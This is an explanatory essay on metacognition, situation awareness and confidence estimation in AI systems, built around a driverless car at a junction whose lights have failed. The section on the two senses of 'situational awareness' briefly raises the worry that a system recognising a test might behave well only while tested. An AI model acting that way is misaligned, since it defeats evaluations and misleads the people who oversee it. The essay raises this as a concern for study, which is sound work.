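# Metacognition and situation awareness in AI systems operating in uncertain environments

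## What metacognition and situation awareness mean

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A student uses it when they notice that they haven't understood a chapter and reread it. Situation awareness is an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The study of metacognition began in psychology. Situation awareness is a concept from human factors, the discipline that fits machines and workplaces to the people who use them, and its first examples were pilots. Both matter for AI systems in uncertain environments, which need to understand their situation and judge how far to trust that understanding.

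Researchers disagree about whether current systems have any such measure. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of work on large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often consider metacognition missing from today's AI. The evidence they report is mixed. In some experiments, models show behaviour that resembles reflection on their own answers, while in others, the models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Part of the disagreement is over terminology. The survey found no agreed definition of metacognition, and papers often apply the word to any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its output.

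### A junction without lights

Suppose a driverless car reaches a crossroads at dusk, and the traffic lights have lost power. City power cuts have put real driverless taxis in this position. A delivery van waits on the left, a cyclist approaches from the right and a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The city's traffic code requires drivers to treat a dead signal as a stop sign.

Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, introduced this three-level definition in 1988. It became the standard one, and the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still starts from it.

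At the level of perception, the car's software has to detect the van, the cyclist, the pedestrian and the signal heads, along with the position and speed of each. Software that looks only for lit lamps will fail at this level because it will miss an unlit signal.

Comprehension means combining these elements and relating them to what the car is trying to do. The car should infer from the unlit signal and the hesitating van that the power is out, and that the junction is therefore a four-way stop. A car with flawless perception can still fail at comprehension, for instance by assuming that the crossroads never had lights and that its own road has priority.

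Projection means predicting what will happen next. At the junction, the van will probably pull out within two seconds, and the cyclist shows no sign of braking. The National Academies' committee argued that AI systems will need causal models for this step. Here, a forecast based only on how vans usually behave at this junction would wrongly predict that the van will wait for a green light, even though the light will not turn green.

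### The object level and the meta level

All three levels of situation awareness concern the road, and none includes an estimate of how good the car's picture of it is. That picture can be complete and detailed but still wrong. Judging how good it is requires examining the processes that produced it rather than the junction.

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) supplied the vocabulary for describing metacognition. They split cognition into an object level, which deals with the world, and a meta level, which contains a working model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up from the object level to update that model. Control sends information down to start, continue or end an action at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone gives the meta level no new information about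 the object level, so a system that steers itself needs both.

In the car, detecting the van, interpreting the signal and planning a path all belong to the object level. Monitoring might consist of estimating a 0.6 chance that the software has read the junction correctly, and noting that the cameras and the stored map disagree. Control is the car's response to this information, such as slowing down, looking again, calling a remote operator or stopping.

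The meta level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens distinguish this relation from arrangements that lack part of it: a mechanism that issues commands but gets no feedback, a spy who observes everything but can change nothing, and two department chairmen who discuss their departments as equals. The supervisory subsystem of a self-driving vehicle described in *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is like the spy. It tracks operating parameters and reports errors but cannot alter the vehicle's main processes in response. The paper calls such monitoring passive, and it is only half of metacognition because it lacks control.

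Monitoring does not have to be accurate either. Nelson and Narens treat a person's reports about their own mind like a telescope, an instrument whose distortions are worth measuring. Some of these distortions are large. In an experiment that Nelson ran with R. Jacob Leonesio, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49 per cent of the items. Because the students relied on their judgement of their own learning to decide when to stop studying, the error in monitoring caused an error in control.

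Nelson and Narens suggest one source of such errors. Just after study, an item is still in short-term memory, so being able to recall it easily is weak evidence that one will recall it in an exam next week. Consistent with this, preliminary results showed that people predicted later recall better when they judged their learning after a brief delay. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a related case. Information that people process easily is often correct, but in hurried reasoning the same ease produces an illusion of correctness. In both cases the meta level relies on a cue that has stopped predicting success, and much of the trouble with machine confidence arises in a similar way.

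People also seem to monitor their own knowledge in more than one way. Nelson and Narens distinguish retrospective monitoring, which is confidence in an answer already given, from prospective monitoring, which is about future performance. The three kinds of prospective judgement are how hard an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall. These judgements correlate only weakly with each other, so an AI system that grades its finished answers well may not be able to predict which tasks it will fail.

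### Chance, ignorance and distribution shift

A system can be unsure because the outcome depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). It can use the same number to express either kind.

Two cars at the dark junction both put the probability that the van will go first at 0.5. Car A has records of 1,000 vans at dead signals, of which 500 went first. Car B has no records. Both use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability by adding one to the number of times the event happened and dividing by the number of cases plus two. This gives 501/1,002 for car A and 1/2 for car B. Both cars then see three more vans go first. Car A's estimate rises to 504/1,005, or about 0.501, while car B's rises to 4/5, or 0.8. More observation changes an estimate a great deal when its uncertainty comes from ignorance, but hardly at all when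 it comes from chance.

Car B therefore has good reason to wait and watch, whereas car A would learn almost nothing by watching more vans and should choose a manoeuvre that is safe whichever way this one goes. Better sensors can shift the boundary between chance and ignorance. If car A had a camera good enough to show the van driver waving it through, some of what it had to treat as chance would turn out to have been ignorance.

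Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system's developers trained it on and the conditions it meets in use. If x is the sensor input and y is the correct response, the training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the data in use follow a distribution Q(x, y), and there is a shift whenever Q differs from P. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a power cut makes dead traffic signals common even if they were very rare in the training data, but the correct response to each one stays the same. In other cases, the relationship between input and response changes. If the car moves to Germany, where drivers at a dead signal follow the priority signs, the same camera image requires different behaviour.

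Some shifts are harmless, such as a new advertisement on the side of a bus. Errors can also occur without shift, as when the van does something improbable on an ordinary day. Shift is dangerous because it increases the system's ignorance without necessarily lowering its confidence. The system learned when to be confident under the old conditions too.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a car logs a confidence level for each judgement, an engineer can compare those levels with what happened. Suppose the log contains ten judgements about other road users, made at two levels of confidence.

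| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. In a perfectly calibrated system, nine in ten of the judgements made at 0.9 are correct. The crudest check compares averages:

Mean confidence = (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.75

Accuracy = (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5

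Overconfidence = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25

Averages can hide errors that point in opposite directions. Expected calibration error avoids this by taking the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, ignoring its sign, and weighting it by the group's share of all judgements:

Expected calibration error = (5/10) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (5/10) × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25

Here the expected calibration error equals the overconfidence because the car's confidence was too high in both groups. If all five judgements at 0.6 had been right, accuracy would have been 0.8 and average confidence only 0.05 below it, but the expected calibration error would have risen to 0.35.

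Discrimination is how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The log has five right judgements (three at 0.9, two at 0.6) and five wrong ones (two at 0.9, three at 0.6), which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong judgement. The right judgement has the higher confidence in 3 × 3 = 9 pairs and the lower in 2 × 2 = 4. The other 12 are ties.

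AUROC = (9 + 12 × ½) / 25 = 15/25 = 0.60

A score of 0.60 is only slightly better than chance, which gives 0.5, and far from perfect separation, which gives 1. A car that acted only on judgements made with 0.9 confidence would still be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% if it acted on every judgement.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Leave the ten judgements as they are and change only the confidence the car reports:

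| Confidence reported | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as logged | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 in place of 0.9, and 0.4 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

Relabelling the confidence scores fixes calibration but does not change discrimination. A car that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this log, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to stop. A claim that a system "knows when it is wrong" therefore needs a measurement of discrimination to support it, because good calibration is not enough.

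Ten judgements are far too few to grade a real system, since one different outcome in a group of five changes that group's accuracy by 0.2. Real systems also report many levels of confidence, which the analyst has to sort into bins, and the choice of bins affects the expected calibration error. AUROC depends on the mix of questions, so a system that faces only trivial and hopeless ones can score well with very little insight into itself.

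Psychologists can partly correct for this dependence on difficulty using signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise, as Liu and colleagues describe. The measure d′ expresses how well someone performs the task, and meta-d′ expresses, in the same units, how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures metacognitive efficiency. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, which means the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as one would expect from someone with half their sensitivity at the task.

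### Where the ideas came from

John Flavell, an American developmental psychologist, introduced the word "metacognition" in the early 1970s. Georghiades (2004) traces it to Flavell's earlier term "metamemory", and by 1979 Flavell was writing about knowledge of cognitive phenomena in general. The idea is much older. Spinoza held that whoever knows something also knows that he knows it, a stronger claim than most psychologists would make. Nelson and Narens took the names of their two levels from mathematics and philosophy, where David Hilbert had written about metamathematics and Rudolf Carnap about metalanguage.

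Fighter pilots talked about "situation awareness" before scientists did. American aircrew back from Korea and Vietnam thought it decisive in a dogfight, where survival depended on anticipating the opponent's next move. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, found that the phrase was rarely used in print before the late 1980s, when Endsley's definition appeared. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, then built the definition into a theory of human decision making, with attention and working memory as the critical limits. A car with a dozen cameras has different limits, so the definition's three levels carry over to machines more easily than the psychology does.

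Researchers dispute how much situation awareness explains. The National Academies' committee cites a meta-analysis by Endsley in which 47 studies found that situation awareness predicted performance. The analysis included only positive, statistically significant correlations, which made this result almost inevitable, so the number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Critics also object to circular reasoning, in which investigators infer from a crew's bad decision that the crew had lost situation awareness, then cite that loss as the cause of the decision. Measuring situation awareness separately from the outcome avoids this problem. Researchers freeze a flight simulator, ask the pilot where the other aircraft are and what they will do next, and score the answers against the simulator's record. An engineer can do the same for a self-driving car by pausing its log at a junction and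 comparing what the software detected, inferred and predicted with what was there and what happened next.

Computer scientists came to metacognition partly through the problem of limited time. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computation as something a program must choose to do, continuing only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the delay. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) describes the recent revival of the field and finds that error detection has advanced furthest, with very little work on control, which is how a system decides what effort to spend and when to give up. In one error-detection system, a neural network fills in a Sudoku grid, a second network flags the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver replaces them. In another, which turns word problems into equations, only 48.8 per cent of the flagged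 answers were actually wrong, yet the system reached 87.7 per cent accuracy because it passed flagged problems to a stronger language model. Shakarian also cites a proof that, in some classification tasks, even very accurate error detection may not permit a correction that raises overall accuracy.

### Two senses of the phrase, and a quarrel over "awareness"

Writers on AI safety often use "situational awareness" to mean a model's awareness of its own circumstances, rather than Endsley's three levels. This awareness consists of knowing what it is, when and where it is running, and whether somebody is testing it. A car whose software correctly registers the dead signal, the van and the cyclist has situation awareness in Endsley's sense. If the software also registers that the crossroads is a replica on a test track and that engineers are scoring the run, the car is aware of its own circumstances.

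A system can have either kind of awareness without the other, and the two raise different worries. Engineers want as much of Endsley's kind as they can get. A system's awareness of its own circumstances is more troubling, because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. The term "situational awareness" can refer to either kind, depending on the paper. Li and colleagues use it for an accurate representation of the external environment, much as Endsley does, and call a system's knowledge of its own identity and limits "self-awareness".

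An older dispute is about whether a machine can be aware of anything. Stanton and colleagues think it can. They see awareness as belonging to a whole system, spread across its people and equipment. Stanton et al. had already argued in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* that this awareness can't be worked out by adding up what each individual is aware of. One of their cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. As they describe it, the aeroplane and its cockpit systems were not aware of the current airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew were unaware of why. The idea also applies to the dark junction, where the car has the camera images, a remote operator may have heard that the whole district is without power, and the right decision needs both.

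Endsley treats awareness as a state of a person's mind, so she denies that machines have it. In her view, an instrument holds only information that a person may or may not become aware of. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, her 2015 reply to critics, she reviewed the distributed account and other rival accounts, and attributed the criticisms of her own model to misreadings of it.

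Much of this disagreement is about what "awareness" means. If awareness includes experience, Endsley's denial is plausible, and no record of a car's behaviour could disprove it. If it means only that a system holds accurate information and acts on it, her denial is hard to defend. Li and colleagues use the functional meaning and set consciousness aside as a question that no available test can answer. The National Academies' committee does much the same in a footnote, defining AI "self-awareness" as only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities. Despite her objection, Endsley has addressed the engineering question. She chaired that committee, and its report states that AI systems as well as people will need situation awareness of the world, themselves and others.

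In the sections that follow, "awareness" has only its functional meaning. The car is aware of the dead signal if the signal's failure causes the car's software to represent it as dead, and that representation changes how the car drives.

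## What knowledge about one's own knowledge requires

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has two principles that together describe an agent who can always tell what it knows from what it does not. In the notation used here, Kp means "the agent knows that p", ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then".

Positive introspection: Kp → KKp. If I know p, I know that I know it.

Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If I do not know p, I know that I do not.

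Jaakko Hintikka, who built one of the first such logics in 1962, defended positive introspection for a very demanding kind of knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs the argument, a person knows p in this sense only if no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing it. Finding out that they never knew p would be such a reason, so their evidence must rule that out too. A car at a dark junction has no evidence this strong about anything. It can still have ordinary knowledge, which is a correct representation produced by a reliable process, but both principles are doubtful for knowledge of that kind.

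### Possibilities one has never conceived

Negative introspection is easier to refute. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, borrow a case from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Hart did not know that the regulations would forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knew that he didn't know, since he had never considered the question.

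*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. The car's software lacks information if it cannot tell which of its hypotheses, red, amber or green, is true, but it lacks a conception if it has no hypothesis that the signal is off. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1999) uses K to distinguish three cases. One can be certain about p, one can be consciously uncertain, not knowing p but knowing that one doesn't, or one can fail to know p, fail to know that one fails to know it, and so on without end. Economists reserve the word "unaware" for the last case, which negative introspection rules out.

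The obvious remedy is to give up negative introspection and keep the rest of the usual model. That model starts from a list of possible states of the world. An event is a set of those states, and a rule determines which events the agent knows in each state. Dekel and colleagues proved that the remedy fails. They make three assumptions about an agent who is unaware of some event, such as a power cut:

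1. The agent does not know that the event has happened, and does not know that it does not know.
2. The agent never knows that it is unaware of that particular event.
3. The agent is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If we also make the ordinary assumption that an agent knows whatever is true in every state on the list, then the car cannot be unaware of anything. If it were unaware of the power cut, then by assumption 3 it would also be unaware of its own unawareness. By assumption 1, it would then not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the power cut. But by assumption 2, "the car does not know that it is unaware of the power cut" is true in every state, so the car must know it, which is a contradiction. Replacing the ordinary assumption with another, that whoever knows something also knows what follows from it, is no better, because an agent who is unaware of even one thing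 would then know nothing.

The same list of states is supposed to be both the analyst's and the agent's description of how the world might be, which is a problem when the agent is unaware of a possibility the analyst has listed. An engineer can include "power cut", but a car that is unaware of power cuts has a shorter list. Modica and Rustichini solve this by letting the agent reason perfectly, but only about sentences built from facts it has in mind. So an agent that has never thought of q cannot infer "p or q" from "p".

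Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the 1998 proof shows less than its title claims. The proof imposes its three assumptions in every state of the model, including states that represent only what the agent imagines. If the assumptions have to hold only in states that represent real situations, a three-state model allows unawareness. Fritz and Lederman then prove their own impossibility result, which assumes that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p and of q. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it, and they think the standard models can still handle two of the three. Lacking the concepts looks like the hardest case for these models to handle, because anyone who can conceive of a dead signal beside a waiting van can surely conceive of a dead signal.

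Under these results, an agent can still know that there is something it has not thought of, as Dekel and colleagues say explicitly, but it cannot list its specific gaps. A car could therefore allow for the possibility that it has missed something, but this would not lead it to check for a power cut.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The case against positive introspection depends on the limits of perception. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Timothy Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at an unmarked, one-handed clock. The observer can rule out most positions of the hand but cannot identify the exact one.

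The car has the same difficulty with distances. Suppose its sensor cannot distinguish between distances that differ by a metre or less, and the cyclist is 20 metres away. The car then knows only that the cyclist is between 19 and 21 metres away, so for all it knows, the distance is 20.8 metres. But if the distance were 20.8 metres, the car would know only that the cyclist was between 19.8 and 21.8 metres away, so it would not know that the cyclist was within 21 metres. The car therefore knows that the cyclist is within 21 metres, but does not know that it knows this.

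Each further level of knowledge widens the range by a metre at each end. The narrowest range that the car knows it knows is 18 to 22 metres, and at the third level the range grows to 17 to 23 metres. Giving the car the exact error of its sensor does not help, because the example already assumes that it has this figure. Williamson shows that the failure also occurs in much more complicated models, as long as they treat all positions of the hand alike.

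In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow reply that this gets self-knowledge wrong. They argue that people find out whether they know p by thinking about p, not by inspecting themselves. A traveller deciding whether to pack an address book goes through where each friend lives and concludes that the book can stay at home. The rule is "If p, believe that you know that p". Someone counts as following it only if they start from knowledge of p, so the resulting belief cannot be false. The rule "If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door" can lead to a false belief, because faulty wiring may have set off the bell.

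Williamson objects that their argument groups beliefs by whether they have the same basis. If this grouping must treat all positions of the hand alike, then the observer's belief has either the same basis at every position or a different basis at each one. The first grouping is too coarse for judging whether a belief is reliable, and the second is too fine.

Even if Das and Salow are right, their rule does little to help a machine find its own mistakes. They distinguish following the rule, which starts from knowledge, from merely trying to follow it, which starts from belief. A car that wrongly believes the signal is red and tries to follow the rule will conclude that it knows the signal is red. The car cannot tell from the rule whether it has followed it or only tried to.

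Another defence suits machines better. Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker hold that, in normal conditions, an observer's internal state carries information about the world and also the information that the observer knows it. Software can read its own distance register exactly. If the register holds 20.3 metres and the sensor is working normally, the cyclist is within a metre of that figure, and the car can work out that it knows this. Williamson replies that an observer can have an internal state without reading it. A person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. This objection is weaker for a digital register than for a brain.

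But the phrase "working normally" limits the defence. Williamson works out what follows for an observer in abnormal conditions whose internal state is the same as it would be in normal ones. The observer does not know that conditions are normal. It also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because for all it can tell, conditions are normal. Positive introspection still holds, but negative introspection fails precisely when conditions have changed.

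Philosophers still disagree about positive introspection, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Hawthorne and Goldstein (2024), in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, imagine a man who says that he knows p but lacks a hundred levels of knowledge about it. If the principle were true, he would know that he had all hundred levels and would not deny it. Kevin Dorst, by contrast, argues in *Abominable KK Failures* (2019) that if the principle is false, people should sometimes be able to assert sentences such as "If I don't know that the light is red, it's red", which nobody can sensibly say.

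### A closed list of hypotheses

The same problem appears in systems that use probabilities. Suppose the car has three hypotheses about the signal and detects no lit lamp. Its designers allowed for a failed lamp or a missed detection, and judged these most likely when the signal is red. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of these products.

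| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of seeing no lit lamp | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 95.2% |
| Amber | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.5% |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 4.3% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00105 | 100% |

The car is 95% sure the light is red, so it stops and waits for a green light that will not come. But the total, which is the probability of this observation under the car's own model, is only 0.00105, or about one in 950. Dividing by the total (normalising) discards this evidence that the model fits poorly. If all three chances in the third column were a hundred times larger, the observation would have had an unremarkable probability of 0.105, but the posteriors would be the same.

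A second camera frame makes things worse if the software treats it as independent evidence, because the software's confidence in red then rises from 95% to 99.8%. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that a poor prior has less influence as data accumulate, and considers a wrong model of how the data arise somewhat more troublesome. More data only help the car choose among the hypotheses it has.

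Now add a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.001 and a 0.9 chance of no lit lamp, and scale the other priors down to make room:

Probability of "none of these" = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.999 × 0.00105) = 0.46

The probability of red drops to 51%. After the second frame, this car assigns a 99.8% probability to the signal being in none of its three normal states, whereas the first car's probability of red rose close to 100% after the same frame.

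Someone had to choose both of the new numbers. With a prior of 0.0001, "none of these" would have a probability of only 8% after the first frame, and with a prior of 0.01 it would have 90%. The 0.9 is even more questionable, because a true catch-all covers everything that nobody has thought of, and nobody can say how often that would produce a dark signal. Whoever chose 0.9 was already thinking of something like a power cut, so the calculation works because a designer had the concept that the car lacked.

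Statisticians can detect that a model fits badly without identifying the cause. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi argue that a model does not have to contain every possible truth, provided that its users check its predictions against the data. A low probability alone does not indicate a bad fit, because any complete camera image is extremely improbable. Users instead check whether the data are unusual compared with data the model would generate. If the model predicts ten or eleven dark signals among the 10,000 a fleet passes each day, several hundred in one evening would show that the model was wrong. Someone still has to decide that dark signals are worth counting. And as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, a failed check may give little guidance on how to build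 a better model.

*Intelligent prospector v2.0* (2024), which describes a system for planning exploratory drilling, gets around the problem of the catch-all's likelihood by adding a hypothesis that is certainly false, that the rock is random noise with no spatial pattern. If noise explains the borehole data much better than all the geologists' hypotheses do, those hypotheses must all be wrong. In the paper's test, each incorrect hypothesis eventually lost to noise, one of them after seven boreholes, and the correct hypothesis never did. If all the geologists' hypotheses lose, someone has to add new ones.

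It is hard to add hypotheses midway through Bayesian inference and keep the usual guarantees. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn devised an "open-minded" form of Bayesian reasoning that can add new hypotheses as people propose them. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that their version loses the standard guarantee that predictions will converge on those of the true hypothesis, and gives a modified version that restores a form of it.

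### First-order and second-order uncertainty

Every probability in the tables is about the signal rather than the car. Researchers have long disagreed about whether metacognition also requires a representation of one's own mental states. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that introspection requires such a representation. Sonntag (2008), in *On Introspection, Metacognitive Control and Augmented Data Mining Live Cycles*, reports that McCarthy defined introspection as a machine having a belief about its own mental state rather than about the world.

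Much of the argument has been about animals. Robert Hampton's 2001 paper *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* describes an experiment in which a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive reward. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test. They did better on the tests they had chosen to take, which suggests that they declined when they had forgotten.

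Peter Carruthers, in *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), argued that first-order states alone, such as beliefs that can be strong or weak, can explain results like these. A monkey with a weak memory of the picture has a weak expectation of getting the better food, so the certain reward is more attractive. The strength of the memory affects the choice, but the monkey does not have to represent the memory as a memory, or as its own.

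J. David Smith and colleagues, who ran many of the experiments, replied with tests designed to rule out simpler explanations. In one, they withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials and then gave it out of order, so the monkeys could not easily learn from rewards which stimuli to avoid. The monkeys still declined the difficult trials. This counts against the idea that they had merely learned to avoid certain stimuli, but not against Carruthers's account, since weak beliefs do not depend on immediate feedback. The philosopher Joëlle Proust takes a middle position, arguing that an animal can monitor its own thinking through feelings such as ease or effort without having any concept of a mind.

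For an engineer, first-order uncertainty is often enough. If the car slows down whenever no hypothesis about the van has a high probability, it handles familiar kinds of doubt well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would give the car credit for this because the framework assesses what a system can do, not how it works.

First-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the world, is not enough when the process that produces the probabilities is faulty. Suppose a self-driving car starts with a 20% chance that a cyclist is approaching, and its detector reports nobody. If the detector misses 2% of cyclists and never gives false alarms, the chance of a cyclist falls to 0.5%. If it misses 30% at dusk, the chance is still 7%. To arrive at 7%, the car needs an estimate of how often its detector misses cyclists at dusk.

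A program can learn such an estimate without anyone telling it the right answers. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, built a program called MetaGen that receives only the outputs of an object detector and assumes that the same objects are present in every view of a scene. Suppose the detector reports a cone and a cylinder in the first view, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in the second, and only a cone in the third. The most likely explanation is that the scene contained a cone and a cylinder, and that the detector missed the cylinder once and reported a sphere that wasn't there. MetaGen therefore raises its estimates of how often the detector misses cylinders and falsely reports spheres, and uses the new estimates to interpret other scenes.

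Across 35,000 simulated detectors, MetaGen's final judgements about which objects were present were right 85.6% of the time. A majority rule, which accepted any object that appeared in more than half of the views, was right 80.3% of the time. A version of MetaGen with error rates fixed at their average starting values reached 80.7%, so representing the error rates added almost nothing, and the gain came from learning them. The advantage was greatest with fairly noisy detectors, where MetaGen scored 58.9% and the majority rule 19.2%. These accuracy figures come from synthetic data, not from the separate demonstrations with a real detector.

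It is debatable whether MetaGen has second-order representations in the philosophers' sense, because it treats an error rate as one more unknown quantity and could estimate the error rates of another car's camera in the same way. Safety depends less on that question than on whether the estimate is accurate and changes how the car interprets its camera images.

### Who monitors the monitor?

MetaGen can be wrong about the detector too. It assumes that objects stay put, so a cyclist who rides out of sight between two views looks like a missed detection. MetaGen also has a fixed list of object categories, so the car's original problem recurs in its monitor. A second monitor could check MetaGen, but it would need checking too.

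Williamson raises a similar regress about perception. Suppose looking at a clock produced a perfect image of it in the brain. Someone would still have to read the time from the image. If a little observer inside the head did so, we would then have to explain how that observer reads it.

Extra monitors help if they fail in different ways. Suppose a car makes 100 errors and a monitor catches 90. A second monitor that catches 90% of the remaining ten, regardless of which errors the first missed, leaves one. But if both monitors learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, the second may catch none of the ten. For example, if power cuts are missing from the car's training data, they are probably missing from its monitor's too.

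If a system had to be certain of each level before relying on the one below, the regress would prevent it from relying on any level. Williamson's argument suggests that no system could meet that standard, because the car's knowledge of the distance gets vaguer with every level. In practice, outside evidence can end the regress. An engineer can compare the car's logged confidence with what happened, without trusting the monitor or adding another above it. But the comparison covers only conditions the car has already met, so at an unfamiliar junction the car must still rely on assumptions that it cannot check at the time.

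### Working requirements

A system needs six things to know how far to trust its understanding of a changing situation, and none of them requires perfect introspection.

- A reliability signal, which is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. The 95% for red was a correct calculation from the car's assumptions, but it was no guide to whether those assumptions fitted the junction.
- Detection of the unfamiliar. Normalised probabilities compare only the hypotheses on the list, so the system needs a separate measure of how badly all of them fit, such as a predictive check or a detector for unusual inputs.
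- An updated picture of the situation. Because a second look at the dead signal made one car surer of red and the other surer that something was wrong, the system must be able to revise its list of hypotheses as well as their probabilities.
- A self-model, which records what the system does well and badly and in which conditions, like the detector that misses more cyclists at dusk.
- Access to inner states. A camera fault or a conflict between two sensors can improve a judgement only if it reaches the process that makes the judgement. Whether language models have such access to their own states is a question for experiment, since a model can produce a plausible report about itself without it.
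- A link to action. A car that gives 46% to "none of these" and still waits for green has gained nothing from its doubt. The estimate has to be able to change what the car does.

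## How AI systems estimate whether an answer is right

Engineers can get a confidence score for a language model's answer by calculating it from the probabilities the model uses to generate text, asking the model for a number, checking whether repeated attempts agree, training a separate classifier on the model's internal activations, or training the model to predict its own accuracy. All of these methods produce a score for nearly any question, including questions where the score doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

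Suppose someone asks a model what a driver in Germany should do at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. The options are (A) treat the junction as a four-way stop, (B) follow the priority signs, (C) wait for the lights to return and (D) give way to larger vehicles. The right answer is B, but American rules may dominate the model's training text.

### Output probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. For longer answers, researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score low merely for being long.

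In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether the probabilities that models with up to 52 billion parameters assign to answers match how often those answers are right. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities matched its success rates well, and calibration improved with size. The lettering mattered because in free text, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although they are the same answer, so a low probability may reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact.

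The probabilities also compare only the options given. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it. The driverless car had a similar problem because it could only choose between red, amber and green.

### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, even if the company that runs it keeps the token probabilities private. But the model generates its reply, such as 95%, in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may have little to do with how often the model is right. The numbers are also coarse. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuyang Dai in which over three quarters of the confidence ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings.

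Stated confidence may also measure something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later either committed to the answer or abstained. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Recalibrated token probabilities followed correctness more closely.

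### Agreement among repeated samples

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. Researchers ask the question several times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of the model's confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn, but the disagreement alone would have been enough to flag them as guesses.

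Sampling takes more computation, and for longer answers it also requires deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Including five sampled answers in the prompt for comparison improved these judgements markedly on short-answer tasks, but less on mathematics and programming problems that need long answers.

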